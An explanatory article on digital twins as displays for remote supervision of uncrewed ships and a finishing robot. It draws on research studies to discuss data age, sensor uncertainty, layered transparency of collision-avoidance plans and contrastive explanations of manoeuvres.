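# Digital twins as displays of an automated system's state and plans, and their limits for oversight

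## What a digital twin is and what a remote operator uses it for

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine, ship or plant that repeatedly takes in data from its physical counterpart, so that its state follows that of the real thing. Engineers build twins to plan maintenance, trace faults and test changes before making them. Twins also serve as displays for remote supervision. Someone supervising a ship from a distance cannot look out of the window or listen to the engine, so they watch the model instead. The remote machine is called the asset, and the person who watches it and can intervene is called the operator.

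Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, trace the digital twin to the "living models" of NASA's Apollo programme, simulators that continuously took in spacecraft data to assess the craft's health. Michael Grieves proposed a similar model for managing products in the early 2000s. A 2010 NASA roadmap defined the digital twin as a simulation that uses sensor updates and fleet history to follow one as-built vehicle through its life.

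### Twin, shadow and model

Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted such systems into three classes by how data move between the physical and digital sides, and many later writers have kept these classes. With a digital model, people transfer data by hand in both directions. A digital shadow receives data from the physical asset automatically but sends nothing back. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car's digital dashboard, where the displayed speed and mileage change with the car, but changing the display would not affect the car. A digital twin proper also sends data back automatically, so a change in the twin changes the asset.

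Writers disagree about whether a person may supply the return flow from the twin to the asset. Liu and David require the twin itself to be able to control the asset, so they exclude monitoring software. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) also makes two-way interaction central to its definition, but it accepts feedback with a human in the loop and adds that a twin must be able to predict. Liu and David mention two intermediate kinds. A human-supervised twin could control the asset but is not permitted to. A human-actuated twin has no means of controlling the asset, so it issues work orders to people.

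The broader sense is the useful one for remote oversight because the operator usually provides the return flow from the model to the ship. A shadow is enough for watching the ship, but to stop or redirect it the operator needs a channel back to it, either through the model or through separate controls.

Everyday usage is much looser than any of these definitions. Kritzinger and colleagues found little literature on full twins and more on models and shadows. Liu and David complain that people too readily label shadows as twins, but concede that "twin" has become an umbrella term. *Digital twins in tourism* (2025) covers 34 studies of tourism "twins". In 17 of them, data flowed only one way, and most of the others influenced the physical side indirectly, without automated control. Vendors are no stricter. The definitions that Liu and David quote from Nvidia and Dassault Systèmes describe virtual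 representations and 3D models, and neither requires live data.

Even a careful scale can use the word "twin" loosely. Menges and Rasheed (2024), in *Digital Twin for Autonomous Surface Vessels*, grade twins from level 0 to level 5. A level 0 twin needs no data connection, and the ship may not exist yet. At level 1, data stream one way, from ship to model. Under Kritzinger's classes, level 0 would be a model and level 1 a shadow. A product sold as a twin may well be either, but the counts above are of papers, and how often commercial products are mislabelled is unknown. A buyer learns more from asking which data arrive, how often, and what can be sent back than from the label.

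### One operator, several ships

In supervisory control, a computer steers the asset from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. For ships, this work happens on shore in a remote operation centre. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes modes of operation for these centres that range from passive monitoring to active remote control. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), a survey of 100 studies on autonomous ships, distinguishes remote supervision from remote control. The only control decision a supervising operator makes is whether to take over. The operator can get this wrong by taking over needlessly, failing to take over, or taking over at the wrong moment.

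An uncrewed coastal ship, for example, is travelling at 12 knots, or 6.2 metres a second. Another motor vessel approaches on a crossing course from starboard, so the international collision regulations require the uncrewed ship to keep clear. Its collision avoidance system is software that must detect the other vessel, recognise the risk of collision and choose a manoeuvre in time to avoid it. One operator on shore is watching several ships, including this one.

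The staffing in this example is realistic. Ocean Infinity, a company that runs uncrewed and lean-crewed vessels, describes its own operations in MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*. A small onshore team oversees several surveillance vessels at once and makes decisions from integrated data because nobody is there to look. Zhang and colleagues report a more explicit scheme in which one operator supervises up to six ships and gives each about ten minutes an hour. Between checks, a ship sails for fifty minutes and covers ten nautical miles at 12 knots. The scheme is meant for open sea with little traffic and assumes that events such as a coastal crossing will be rare. Zhang and colleagues doubt that current interfaces support good monitoring of even one uncrewed vessel.

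### One update, from sensor to command

The operator's view of the crossing starts with data from a radar, a camera or a satellite receiver on the ship. Sensors miss anything beyond their range or behind a headland, and drift, noise and poor calibration add errors to what they do pick up.

Software on board then merges the readings into a state estimate, the system's best calculation of its own condition and surroundings. A common tool for this is the Kalman filter, which predicts the ship's position from its last known motion and then takes a weighted average of the prediction and the new measurement. The filter reduces noise but can lag behind a sudden change. This is also the first stage that produces numbers no instrument measured. Menges and Rasheed note that some quantities are hard to measure directly, so a model has to infer them from others.

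Next the ship sends part of the estimate ashore as telemetry, a stream of measurements and status messages. Designers choose which part to send, and if they leave out a doubtful radar echo, the operator will never know of it, however good the connection. The link delays every message and drops some, which increases the age of information, the time since the ship generated the newest data on display. Each second of age puts the real ship another 6.2 metres ahead of its displayed position.

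Between messages from the ship, the digital twin ashore can either freeze the last known position or extrapolate, calculating a present position from old data and a model of how the ship moves. Extrapolation gives a smoother and often more accurate picture, but the position shown is still an estimate, and its quality depends on the motion model.

A laboratory at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology has built a small-scale version of most of this chain. The system described in *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (Gezer, Moreau and colleagues, 2025) tracks small model ships with cameras mounted along a wave basin, filters the measurements on board, and streams each ship's state into a 3D scene. An operator at a separate location sends back joystick commands, waypoints and speeds. Gezer and colleagues specify that their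 "digital twin" is a visualization and remote-control environment, not a predictive model that updates itself. They report that hardware limited the responsiveness of the monitoring, but they do not quantify the effect.

In one test, the same control software steered a one-metre vessel around a square in both a simplified simulator and a basin of calm water. The typical (root-mean-square) heading error was 0.4 degrees in the simulator and 4.3 degrees in the basin, mainly because the simulator didn't model the thrusters' behaviour or any outside disturbance. A display running on that simulator alone would have shown the vessel holding its heading much more steadily than it did in the water.

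The display turns all this into pictures, which tend to hide uncertainty. A ship's hull drawn on a chart looks just as solid when its position is a guess. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), which describes a twin of a research reactor, calls for a twin to preserve uncertainty bounds as it turns raw measurements into information operators can act on. That twin's demonstration room works both online, while the reactor runs, and offline for training, so a screen's appearance doesn't prove that its data are live.

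The information on a display can change how the operator acts. Zhang and colleagues describe a bridge-simulator study in which an operator faced the same encounter twice, first with radar information alone and then with a narrow camera view added. With the camera, the operator manoeuvred more cautiously, slowing down before turning sharply, and said afterwards that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment.

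Finally, the command travels back over the link, and the ship has moved by the time it arrives. Menges and Rasheed warn that an autonomous twin with a limited model of the situation could send faulty commands to its asset. A person who relies on the same twin runs the same risk of sending a faulty command.

### Three things a twin can mirror

Most descriptions of digital twins concern the physical asset. Liu and David's examples are twins of a robotic assembly system, a building and a greenhouse, and their models cover geometry, movement, heat and energy. For the coastal ship, a twin of this kind shows position, heading, speed and the condition of the engines. It could meet every definition above without showing the operator whether the ship has detected the crossing vessel. The display would look the same whether the ship has failed to detect the other vessel or has detected it and will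 turn in a minute, because in both cases the ship is holding a steady course at 12 knots.

A twin can also show the surroundings as the system perceives them, including the objects it is tracking, how it has classified each one, and where it expects them to go. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) points out that people and AI systems have different sensors and will probably interpret what they gather differently, so their pictures of a situation can easily diverge. An operator who can see the system's picture may notice the divergence, provided there is something to compare it with. If the ship's sensors miss the crossing vessel altogether, a twin that accurately mirrors the system's perception shows empty water, and the operator needs an independent source, such as raw camera video or a shore radar, to discover the mistake.

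The third candidate is the decision software. In the simplest version, the ship sends its chosen route and next manoeuvre, and the twin displays them. A more ambitious proposal is to run a second copy of the software at the operator's site, where it could keep calculating the ship's likely choices after the link fails. Either way, the operator can learn that the ship is going to turn to starboard before it starts to turn.

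A supervisor can see how the system interprets its surroundings and what it is about to do only if the digital twin mirrors the system's perception and decisions. A detailed 3D model of the hull shows neither, so a plain chart with tracked objects and a planned route may be more useful.

### What the operator needs to know

Situation awareness is the usual measure of how well an operator understands events. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies committee on human-AI teaming adopts, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. In the crossing encounter, the operator needs to perceive the vessel to starboard, understand that the courses converge and that the uncrewed ship must give way, and anticipate the ship's turn and roughly where both vessels will be afterwards. The committee cites a meta-analysis that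 found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, but it does not say how many studies tested for this link and did not find it.

Uncertainty enters at each of these levels. Old or missing data impair perception, and misclassifying a fishing boat as a ferry impairs understanding. A poor model of how ships move impairs anticipation even when everything on the screen is correct.

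Transparency means showing what a system perceives, decides and plans. On the operator's chart, a planned turn might appear as a line that bends to starboard, with the time the turn will begin. The National Academies committee calls this display transparency and links it to real-time understanding of the system's actions.

An explanation is an account of why the system chose one action over another. In this example, the explanation is that the other vessel is to starboard, the rules require the ship to give way, and slowing down would have left too small a margin. Zhang and colleagues stress that even a fully transparent system is not necessarily explainable, because an explanation works only if the user understands it. They also find that explanations improve understanding more reliably than they improve trust. Some maritime authors use "explainable AI" and "automation transparency" for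 the same thing.

In the committee's opinion, operators under time pressure will decide mainly from what the display shows in real time, and explanations will mostly help them understand the system better on later occasions. When there is time to review an explanation, it can affect the decision directly. Both situations occur on ships. If the system detects a crossing fifteen minutes ahead, the operator has time to read the system's reasons and question them, but with two minutes left, the operator has little more than the planned track to go on.

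## Showing what the system senses

At any moment, an operator supervising the coastal ship can leave it alone, approve a manoeuvre it proposes, override that manoeuvre with a different one, order it to stop, or take over the steering. Designers can use these choices to decide what to display. The operator needs to see the facts that would change the choice, early enough to act on them. Readings that could never change it can stay in a log on board.

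### From decisions to data

For a master's thesis on ferries in Gothenburg, *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries*, Yang (2026) designed an interface around a deliberately short list of commands. The operator can hold or stop a ferry, acknowledge an alert, approve a limited recommendation or escalate the problem, but cannot steer. The interface therefore has two main screens. One shows which ferry in the fleet needs attention, and the other shows the evidence and possible responses for the event the operator has selected. Smaller read-only screens show individual ferries. Two participants in the ferry project reviewed the prototype and found its overall logic understandable, but Yang does not present their review as validation.

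For the coastal ship's crossing encounter, the same exercise gives roughly this:

| Decision | Facts that could change it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Whether the ship has detected the other vessel; whether the courses converge | Recurs at every check |
| Approve | The planned turn, the expected passing distance, other traffic near the new course | Before the turn begins |
| Override | The same facts, plus water depth and room for a different manoeuvre | Early enough to send a new order and for the ship to carry it out |
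| Stop | Distance to the other vessel, the ship's stopping distance, traffic astern | While the ship can still stop short of the danger |
| Take over | All of the above, plus the condition of the engine, rudder and link | Early enough for the operator to understand the situation first |

Approving and overriding also depend on the ship's plan, which some designers present in layers of increasing detail. The rest of the table is about the ship and its surroundings.

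Taking over is the most demanding task because the operator has to understand the situation before touching the controls. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how long that takes. They sent an online questionnaire to shipping companies and seafarers' associations, and 47 master mariners (officers qualified to captain large ships) completed it. The questions concerned ordinary crewed ships. For a captain resting in the cabin, a ship run by a junior officer is much like an automated one until the officer calls for help.

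The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. In their most stressful incident, they recalled needing an average of 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 minutes to avert the danger. In their most recent incident, the averages were 3.2 and 10.3 minutes. At 12 knots, a ship covers just over a kilometre in 3.1 minutes.

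A design shouldn't rely on the five-minute difference between the average time available in the stressful incidents and the average time captains said they needed. Some captains said they could need ten minutes in an emergency, which is longer than the average time available in those incidents. The time captains said they needed had practically no correlation with their experience.

These figures are recollections from a small sample, and they include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator already at the controls doesn't have to make. Wróbel and colleagues cite estimates of around 20 seconds or more for people already in place, and Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, used windows of 20 and 60 seconds in a simulator. But an operator who has just been looking at another ship needs time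 to understand the situation, and there is no officer on the bridge to explain it.

The captains rated the officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37 stressful incidents, but the bridge alarms and automatic messages as effective in only 18. They called the alarms ineffective in 11. On an uncrewed ship, the automatic message may be all the operator gets at first. It should therefore say more than "Collision warning" and include what a good watch officer would mention: where the other vessel is, what the ship has already done about it, and how much time is left.

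Machinery decisions are usually slower, but the relevant readings are harder to pick out. Han, Abeysiriwardhane and colleagues (2025), in *Situation awareness information requirement for marine engine room monitoring*, used goal-directed task analysis, which breaks an operator's goal into questions and asks experts what information would answer each one. They interviewed 31 senior marine engineers for about 78 hours in total, covering nine types of machinery and twelve systems. For example, the current pressure is not enough to judge whether a boiler is producing enough steam. An engineer also wants the target pressure, the pressures at which the boiler starts and stops automatically, and the load.

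Han and colleagues produced lists of information, but even a complete list doesn't guarantee a usable screen. They recount that MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships, found it technically possible to monitor every engine-room measurement from shore, but that the operator still had to make sense of the measurements. MUNIN's *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (2015) describes the tests of its control centre as mostly successful and the tests of its remote manoeuvring support as not fully successful. It calls the centre highly complex and says more research is needed before anyone uses such a system in real life.

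### What a ship symbol can hide

The operator's chart shows the crossing vessel as a small triangle, but it doesn't show whether the vessel's position is measured, estimated or assumed, which sensor it came from, how uncertain it is, or when the data were generated. How far the operator should trust the position depends on all four.

A measured value, such as the range of a radar echo, comes directly from an instrument. An estimated value, such as a course based on a series of echoes, is calculated from measurements. An assumed value is not based on a current measurement. For example, the software may treat a vessel it can no longer detect as holding its course, or give an unidentified vessel a standard length.

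Suppose the display shows a vessel as a triangle four nautical miles off the starboard bow. The triangle looks the same to the operator in each of the following cases. Its position might come from a two-second-old radar echo that agrees with the vessel's broadcast over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system ships use to report their identity, position, course and speed. It might come from a ten-second-old AIS broadcast alone. Or rain may have hidden the radar echo forty seconds ago, and the software has been moving the triangle along the vessel's last known course since then.

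The differences are large enough to matter. A vessel at 12 knots travels about 250 metres in forty seconds. If it turned by 30 degrees just as the echo disappeared, then forty seconds later it is about 130 metres from its triangle, and the triangle points the wrong way. A position based on fresh data can be just as far out, because at four nautical miles an error of one degree in the radar bearing also shifts the position by about 130 metres.

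The operator needs to know about such an error if it could change their decision. An error of 130 metres makes no difference when the expected passing distance is two kilometres, but at 200 metres it could determine whether the operator overrides the ship or leaves it alone. The display should show uncertainty prominently when the true value could lie on either side of a limit that affects the decision.

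Some of this information already exists in surveillance software. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, has demonstrated how a remote operation centre could use a system that merges radar and AIS data into one traffic picture. The display shows whether each vessel is known from radar, AIS or both. For a radar track, the software calculates uncertainty from the radar's errors in range and bearing and the track's behaviour over time, and expresses it as a track quality score. From this score alone, an operator can't tell whether the data are poor because the vessel is far away or manoeuvring. SINTEF's demonstrations were technical and did not test how operators used the picture.

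Less guidance is available on how to show these distinctions. A designer could use a solid outline for a measured position and a dashed one for an assumed position, and print the age beside any symbol older than a set limit. In *Remote Supervision of Autonomous Ships*, Braseth, Kaarstad and Høstmark (2023) used earlier simulator studies and a workshop with experienced navigators to draw up principles for displays that operators can take in quickly. They say the principles still need adapting to particular operational situations.

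With forty vessels on the chart, showing four extra facts about each would cover much of the water. The obvious remedy is to show the essentials and put the rest behind a click. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) describes a test of this idea on engine-room displays. Sixteen marine engineers each monitored a simulated engine room in four scenarios, each nine and a half minutes long with two faults. One version showed only the readings experts had rated important, with the others a click away, and the other version showed everything.

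In two of the scenarios, the engineers found faults about equally well with either display. In the other two, which proved harder, those with the full display understood the machinery's condition better and noticed both faults sooner and more often. Those with the reduced display were more likely to miss that a reading had changed. The researchers had expected people to click only when the main readings left them in doubt, but most clicked continually, which kept their attention on whatever was near the mouse pointer.

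The result goes against a common instinct in display design, but the evidence is fairly thin. The researchers' explanation is that clicking did harm when the workload was already high, but they came to it after the fact, because they judged which scenarios were harder from the engineers' performance. Sixteen people is also a small sample for so many comparisons. Response times differed significantly for two of the four faults, but only the difference for a blocked turbocharger filter would remain significant after a standard correction for making four comparisons. Most of the engineers who commented found the full set of readings manageable, but they were watching one engine room on a 14-inch display, and readings from six ships might not be manageable.

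I would be wary of a chart on which the operator has to click a vessel to learn that its position is forty seconds old, because an operator who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to click. Having the vessel's outline change automatically when its position is old avoids this problem, and the exact age and the sensor's name can stay in a pop-up.

### A robot whose posture was not enough

A display can give the source and age of every item it shows and still lack the information a decision depends on. *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (Outeiro, Holt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case with a robot that smooths 3D-printed metal parts. The robot, a six-jointed arm with a reach of 1.3 metres, uses a three-fingered gripper to hold each part in a bowl of abrasive material. The work is noisy (about 85 decibels), dusty and hard to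 see, so the operator has good reasons to work remotely.

The operator opens the twin in a web browser, on an ordinary screen or in a virtual-reality headset. A message server in the cloud passes the robot's joint positions to the twin and the operator's commands to the robot. To program a movement, the operator drags a model of the arm into a new pose, and the software checks the pose for collisions and impossible joint angles before sending it. The robot's controller then checks the command against its limits again, because a malformed or forged message could bypass the browser. A light curtain blocks remote commands when someone enters the robot's work area.

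The scene contains two arms, a model that the operator moves and a shadow that follows the physical robot's reported position. This lets the operator distinguish what they have asked for from what the robot has done.

Outeiro and colleagues tested the system by picking up a part from a table, placing it in the bowl and programming the finishing movement. Once the robot had settled, no joint in the twin differed from its physical counterpart by more than 0.12 degrees. At full reach, an error of that size in the base joint would misplace the twin's gripper by less than three millimetres. The 0.12-degree figure does not cover the arm in motion, when delay has more effect, and the team did not report how many messages were lost.

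The round trip for a command and its confirmation averaged 563 milliseconds and never took less than 431. In an earlier project on machine tools, the same group had treated 250 milliseconds as the limit for usability. They attribute most of the delay to the program in the robot's controller, which checks for new commands at intervals instead of reacting when one arrives. They infer this from other systems that have used the same messaging protocol with delays of only tens of milliseconds, but they don't report how long each stage took. If they are right, changing the controller program would reduce the delay far more than a faster internet connection would.

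With half a second of delay, the operator moves the arm, waits, and moves it again. This works for recording and checking one pose at a time, but it rules out guiding a tool into contact with a surface. The operator also can't respond to a surprise during a movement faster than the round-trip delay allows.

None of these measurements shows whether the part is smooth. The operator has to decide whether to continue, turn the part in the abrasive or stop, and cannot make that decision from the robot's posture. The operator also cannot infer smoothness from how long the part has been in the bowl. Outeiro and colleagues cite earlier simulation work which found that the abrasive smooths some areas less because it reaches them poorly.

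So the team measured the surface itself. At intervals, they took the part out of the gripper, scanned it with an optical instrument and coloured the part in the twin using the resulting height map, so that the operator can see which areas need more work. They infer that this information is necessary from the decisions the operator has to make. They did not compare operators with and without the map, and they list a user study as future work.

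The bowl had no force, vibration or sound sensors, but the twin lets the operator hide the bowl's walls and look at the part among the abrasive. That view combines the arm's position, measured about half a second earlier, with the surface as measured at the last inspection and the behaviour of the abrasive, which isn't measured at all. The inside of the bowl is the least informative part of the scene, and a realistic picture of it could easily mislead the operator into relying on it most.

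### What the system missed

Outeiro and colleagues knew that their twin lacked surface data and could measure the surface. An undetected vessel is harder to account for because nothing on the chart shows that it is missing. If the twin draws only on the ship's own perception, the operator sees open water and reasonably does not intervene, however often the display updates.

How an operator can find a vessel missing from the digital twin depends on why it is missing. A headland may block the vessel's echo from reaching the radar. The detection software may mistake a weak echo for a wave and discard it. Or the tracking software may merge two vessels close together into one. The ship's raw radar picture would help the operator in the last two cases, but if a headland is in the way, the operator needs a sensor somewhere else.

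A shore radar scans from a different position than the ship, and its detections don't depend on the ship's software. It also picks up craft that carry no AIS transponder, such as kayaks and leisure boats, which SINTEF gives as examples. It covers ships near a harbour but not in mid-ocean.

AIS broadcasts can reveal a large vessel hidden from both radars, since the vessel transmits its own position. But this depends on the vessel transmitting accurate data. SINTEF tested the effect of false data with a program that falsified a vessel's AIS position while it was sailing. Where shore radar covered the area, the fusion software detected the mismatch between the broadcast and the radar and ignored the false position. Outside radar coverage, there was no radar position to compare with the broadcast.

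Ignoring the false report keeps the chart correct, but the operator should still know about it. The ship may be using the same broadcasts for collision avoidance and could be about to steer around a vessel that isn't there. For the same reason, a second source has to be independent of those the ship uses. If the ship missed a kayak because its software relies on AIS, an AIS receiver on shore will miss it too.

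Raw camera images let the operator look for objects that the ship's software failed to recognise. An experienced navigator may spot a small boat that the detector missed. But the operator still sees only what the ship's camera captures, so fog, darkness or a dirty lens can hide objects from both the operator and the software.

The bandwidth needed to send these data varies widely. SINTEF gives no bandwidth figures, but as an illustration, sending 40 bytes per tracked vessel every second would take 16 kilobits a second for fifty vessels. One compressed video stream at 2 megabits a second needs 125 times as much, and a view all round the ship takes several cameras. Shore radar and shore AIS receivers put no load on the ship's link, because their data are already on land. For a coastal ship, they are probably the most worthwhile extra source.

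Operators' attention is harder to plan for. An operator who gives each of six ships ten minutes an hour can't watch all six sets of cameras continuously, and won't see a boat that appears on an unwatched screen. Software can instead compare the ship's list of vessels with the one from shore and alert the operator to any difference. SINTEF's demonstrations included similar automatic alerts for a vessel leaving its planned route and for a simulated close encounter, and both worked technically. But radars also produce false echoes, so an alert for every mismatch would soon become a nuisance. If designers suppress weak echoes, they reintroduce the risk of discarding a real boat.

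A useful mismatch alert would show both pictures side by side, with the time each was last updated, so the operator can see that the shore radar shows a vessel missing from the ship's own list. With fifteen minutes to respond, the operator can switch on the right camera and look. With two minutes left, there may be no time to find out which picture is right, and slowing down for a false echo is usually a much less serious mistake than sailing on towards a real vessel.

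## Showing what the system plans and why

Even when the chart shows the crossing vessel in the right place, the operator can't tell whether the coastal ship's collision avoidance system has planned a turn or has wrongly calculated that the other vessel will pass at a safe distance. To tell in time, the operator needs to see what the system has calculated and what it is going to do.

### Four layers of transparency

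Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, designed a display that adds this information to a radar picture in layers. They began with what navigators do now. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that the work included observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what a supervisor would need to know if a computer took over collision avoidance. The observations and interviews produced a list of facts but did not settle which to show, or when.

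The team sorted the list using a model of human information processing that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. In this model, a person takes in information, analyses it, chooses an action and carries it out. A collision avoidance system goes through the same stages, so *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023) gives each stage a layer: the objects the system has detected, its picture of the risk, its planned actions, and the execution of those actions.

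The display starts with the plan, although the system works from detection to action. Van de Merwe and colleagues reason that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and looks into its reasoning only afterwards. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, found that participants likewise favoured the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next.

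The planned-action layer draws the ship's intended track for the next 18 minutes in three six-minute steps. At 12 knots, a ship covers 3.6 nautical miles in that time. In the published example, the letters "GW" beside the ship mean it intends to give way, and a panel lists its current and next actions, including a 12-degree turn to starboard. The collision regulations call for course changes large enough for the other vessel to notice, so an operator who sees the planned turn on the chart might question whether 12 degrees is enough before the turn begins.

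The risk layer shows the vessel on a collision course in red and any other vessel that could get in the way of the manoeuvre in orange. Labels give the encounter and vessel types. An indicator around the ship shows where it has room to manoeuvre during the next six minutes. Tables at the side list the factors the system considered in choosing a safe speed.

The detection layer marks every object the system has detected with a green circle, an identifier and a preliminary classification. It also lists the condition of the sensors. With this layer and the risk layer on, the operator can tell why the coastal ship is holding its course. A green circle without a red highlight means the system has detected the crossing vessel and classified it as harmless, while no circle means the system hasn't detected it.

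This design has no separate overlay for execution, because the team considers that carrying out a decision involves no further information processing. The panel with the ship's current action shows part of it. But the system can plan a turn that the ship fails to make, for example because the rudder has jammed. Drawing the ship's actual track over the planned one would reveal this, just as the finishing robot's display showed both the pose the operator had requested and the pose the arm had reached.

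Two independent navigators reviewed the layers in five traffic situations. They described aloud how they thought the system would resolve each conflict, not how they would resolve it themselves, and the team revised the display in response. The review tested whether navigators could read the plan, but not whether they supervised better with it. A later experiment in the thesis, with 34 navigators, examines that question. The traffic situations were also fairly simple, since the ship was never in conflict with more than one vessel at a time and the team left out bad weather and technical failures.

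### An alarm display for an operator who was looking elsewhere

An operator watching one ship has time to read these layers, but an operator responsible for six may not have looked at a ship for fifty minutes when its alarm sounds. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2021) proposes a display for this situation that opens automatically when the ship's decision software requests help.

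Porathe's main example of what to avoid is the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the flight system suddenly handed control of a highly automated aircraft to pilots who couldn't make sense of their screens. In Porathe's proposal, the ship's software always has a plan and never hands over control in this way. It may already be carrying out the plan when the display opens, and the operator can overrule it.

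The display begins with a brief update on the situation, with only what the operator needs to decide about the next one to ten minutes. It then shows the route the software has chosen. In Porathe's sketch of a vessel crossing from starboard, this is a solid green line that turns to starboard and passes behind the other vessel, with a certainty score of 98. Dashed green lines mark other routes that comply with the collision regulations, and yellow and red lines mark routes that don't. The operator can override the software by clicking on another line or, as a last resort, by pressing a "manual" button and steering with a joystick. The display also counts down the time left to decide and shows what the software will do if the operator doesn't respond.

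In *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, Madsen and Kim (2024) regard easy access to alternative decisions as part of transparency. Clickable routes are a direct way to provide it. Seeing that a plan is wrong helps an operator little if entering a better one takes several minutes.

If the software is waiting for an answer, the countdown can show when it will stop waiting. If the ship is already turning, the operator needs to know how long an override will still work, which may depend on which alternative they choose. A sharper turn might remain possible for another three minutes, while slowing down might be enough only if it starts within one minute. A single timer can't show both deadlines. At the short end of Porathe's time range, an operator who was busy with another ship may also need much of a one-minute countdown just to understand the update.

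The certainty score has no defined meaning either. Porathe calls it "some kind of certainty index". An operator might take 98 to mean that 98 out of 100 such manoeuvres end safely, or that the software has calculated a 98 per cent probability that it has identified the rule that applies. These two readings would justify different amounts of trust.

Porathe acknowledges that the proposal depends on the software diagnosing problems correctly. If the software doesn't recognise a problem, the display never opens, and if it misunderstands the problem, the operator loses time on irrelevant information. The proposal, which also includes a copy of the decision software ashore, is based on desk research. Pandemic restrictions ruled out interviews and focus groups, and no users tried the display.

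### Why this route and not another

Porathe's coloured lines show which routes the software considered and which of them break the rules, but not why it chose one lawful route over another. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with contrastive explanations, which answer "Why this manoeuvre instead of that one?" The paper cites social science research which found that people who ask for an explanation usually have such a comparison in mind.

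Their method relies on a planner that scores every possible route. *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, by Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, describes its basic version. The planner combines 13 course changes, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, with four engine commands: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. For each of the 52 combinations, it simulates the ship's path and compares it with the other vessels' expected positions.

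Jose and colleagues use a version with seven costs. One is for collision risk and two are for breaking the collision regulations or changing the manoeuvre midway through an encounter. Two more are for departing from the course and speed the autopilot would otherwise follow, and the last two are for changing the ship's previous course and speed. The total cost φ of a route τ is their sum:

φ(τ) = f₁(τ) + f₂(τ) + … + f₇(τ)

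The planner chooses the route with the lowest total, τ\*. To explain why it preferred this route to an alternative, τ′, the software compares the two routes cost by cost. It reports the cost f for which the chosen route offers the greatest improvement, that is, the largest positive value of

f(τ′) − f(τ\*)

In an example with three costs and invented numbers, the chosen route turns to starboard and the alternative is the original route.

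| Cost | Chosen route | Original route | Effect of choosing the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 9 | 7 lower |
| Rule breach | 0 | 4 | 4 lower |
| Course change | 3 | 0 | 3 higher |
| Total | 5 | 13 | 8 lower |

The explanation mentions collision risk because its improvement of 7 is the largest. That number would mean nothing to a navigator, so the software converts it into a related measure, here how close the vessels would come to each other. The operator might read that the turn gives a greater passing distance than the original route. The explanation omits the 3 added for the course change and the 4 subtracted for obeying the rules.

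Leaving out the other factors keeps the explanation short but can mislead the operator. An operator who thinks the system has exaggerated the collision risk might conclude that there is no other reason to turn. But the planner would turn even without that risk, because staying on course breaks a rule and so has a total penalty of 4, compared with 3 for the turn.

The explanation also doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose a smaller turn to starboard has a collision risk of 4, no rule breach and a course-change penalty of 1.5, for a total of 5.5. The chosen route has a lower collision risk than this one too, so the operator gets much the same explanation as before. But the chosen route's total is 8 lower than the original route's and only 0.5 lower than the smaller turn's. Adding the chosen route's main disadvantage would help, as in "passes farther away, but needs a larger turn".

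A comparison also doesn't establish that the chosen route is safe. Johansen and colleagues designed their planner to pick the best available option even when a collision seems unavoidable. A route that "passes farther away than the original route" could still miss the other vessel by only thirty metres. The display should therefore give the expected passing distance as well as the comparison.

Jose and colleagues always compare the chosen route with the original route and one other alternative. To find that alternative, the software keeps only the candidates with a particular feature a navigator might ask about, such as a turn to port or a lower speed, and selects the best-scoring one. The operator could in principle pick the feature, but in the study the researchers picked it for each encounter.

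This method works because the planner's score is a sum of penalties with meaningful names. A planner that learns from trial and error has no such named penalties to display. For one planner of this kind, *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (2024) combines the system's own estimates of danger with a measure of how much attention it gives each surrounding ship. An operator could see which vessel influenced the decision most, but would not get a breakdown into passing distance, rules and course changes.

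### What four officers made of the explanations

Jose and colleagues showed their display to four experienced mariners who held, or had held, senior deck officer certificates. Each watched videos of four simulated encounters in calm conditions on a ferry route. Two encounters involved a single vessel, one approaching head-on and one crossing, and the other two involved two vessels. The display showed the proposed route, the alternative and the original route on a map, with the explanations beside them. The mariners could pause and rewind the videos before writing down whether they accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre.

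All four officers accepted the manoeuvre in both single-vessel encounters. When two vessels approached head-on, three of the four declined it. They wanted to contact the other vessels and then carry out a different manoeuvre, one that breaks a collision regulation. One officer declined in the last encounter. In Porathe's display, the manoeuvre the three officers preferred would have been yellow or red, although experienced mariners considered it the better choice once they had talked to the other ships. Colouring routes by rule compliance is useful, but the operator shouldn't read the colours as a ranking of safety.

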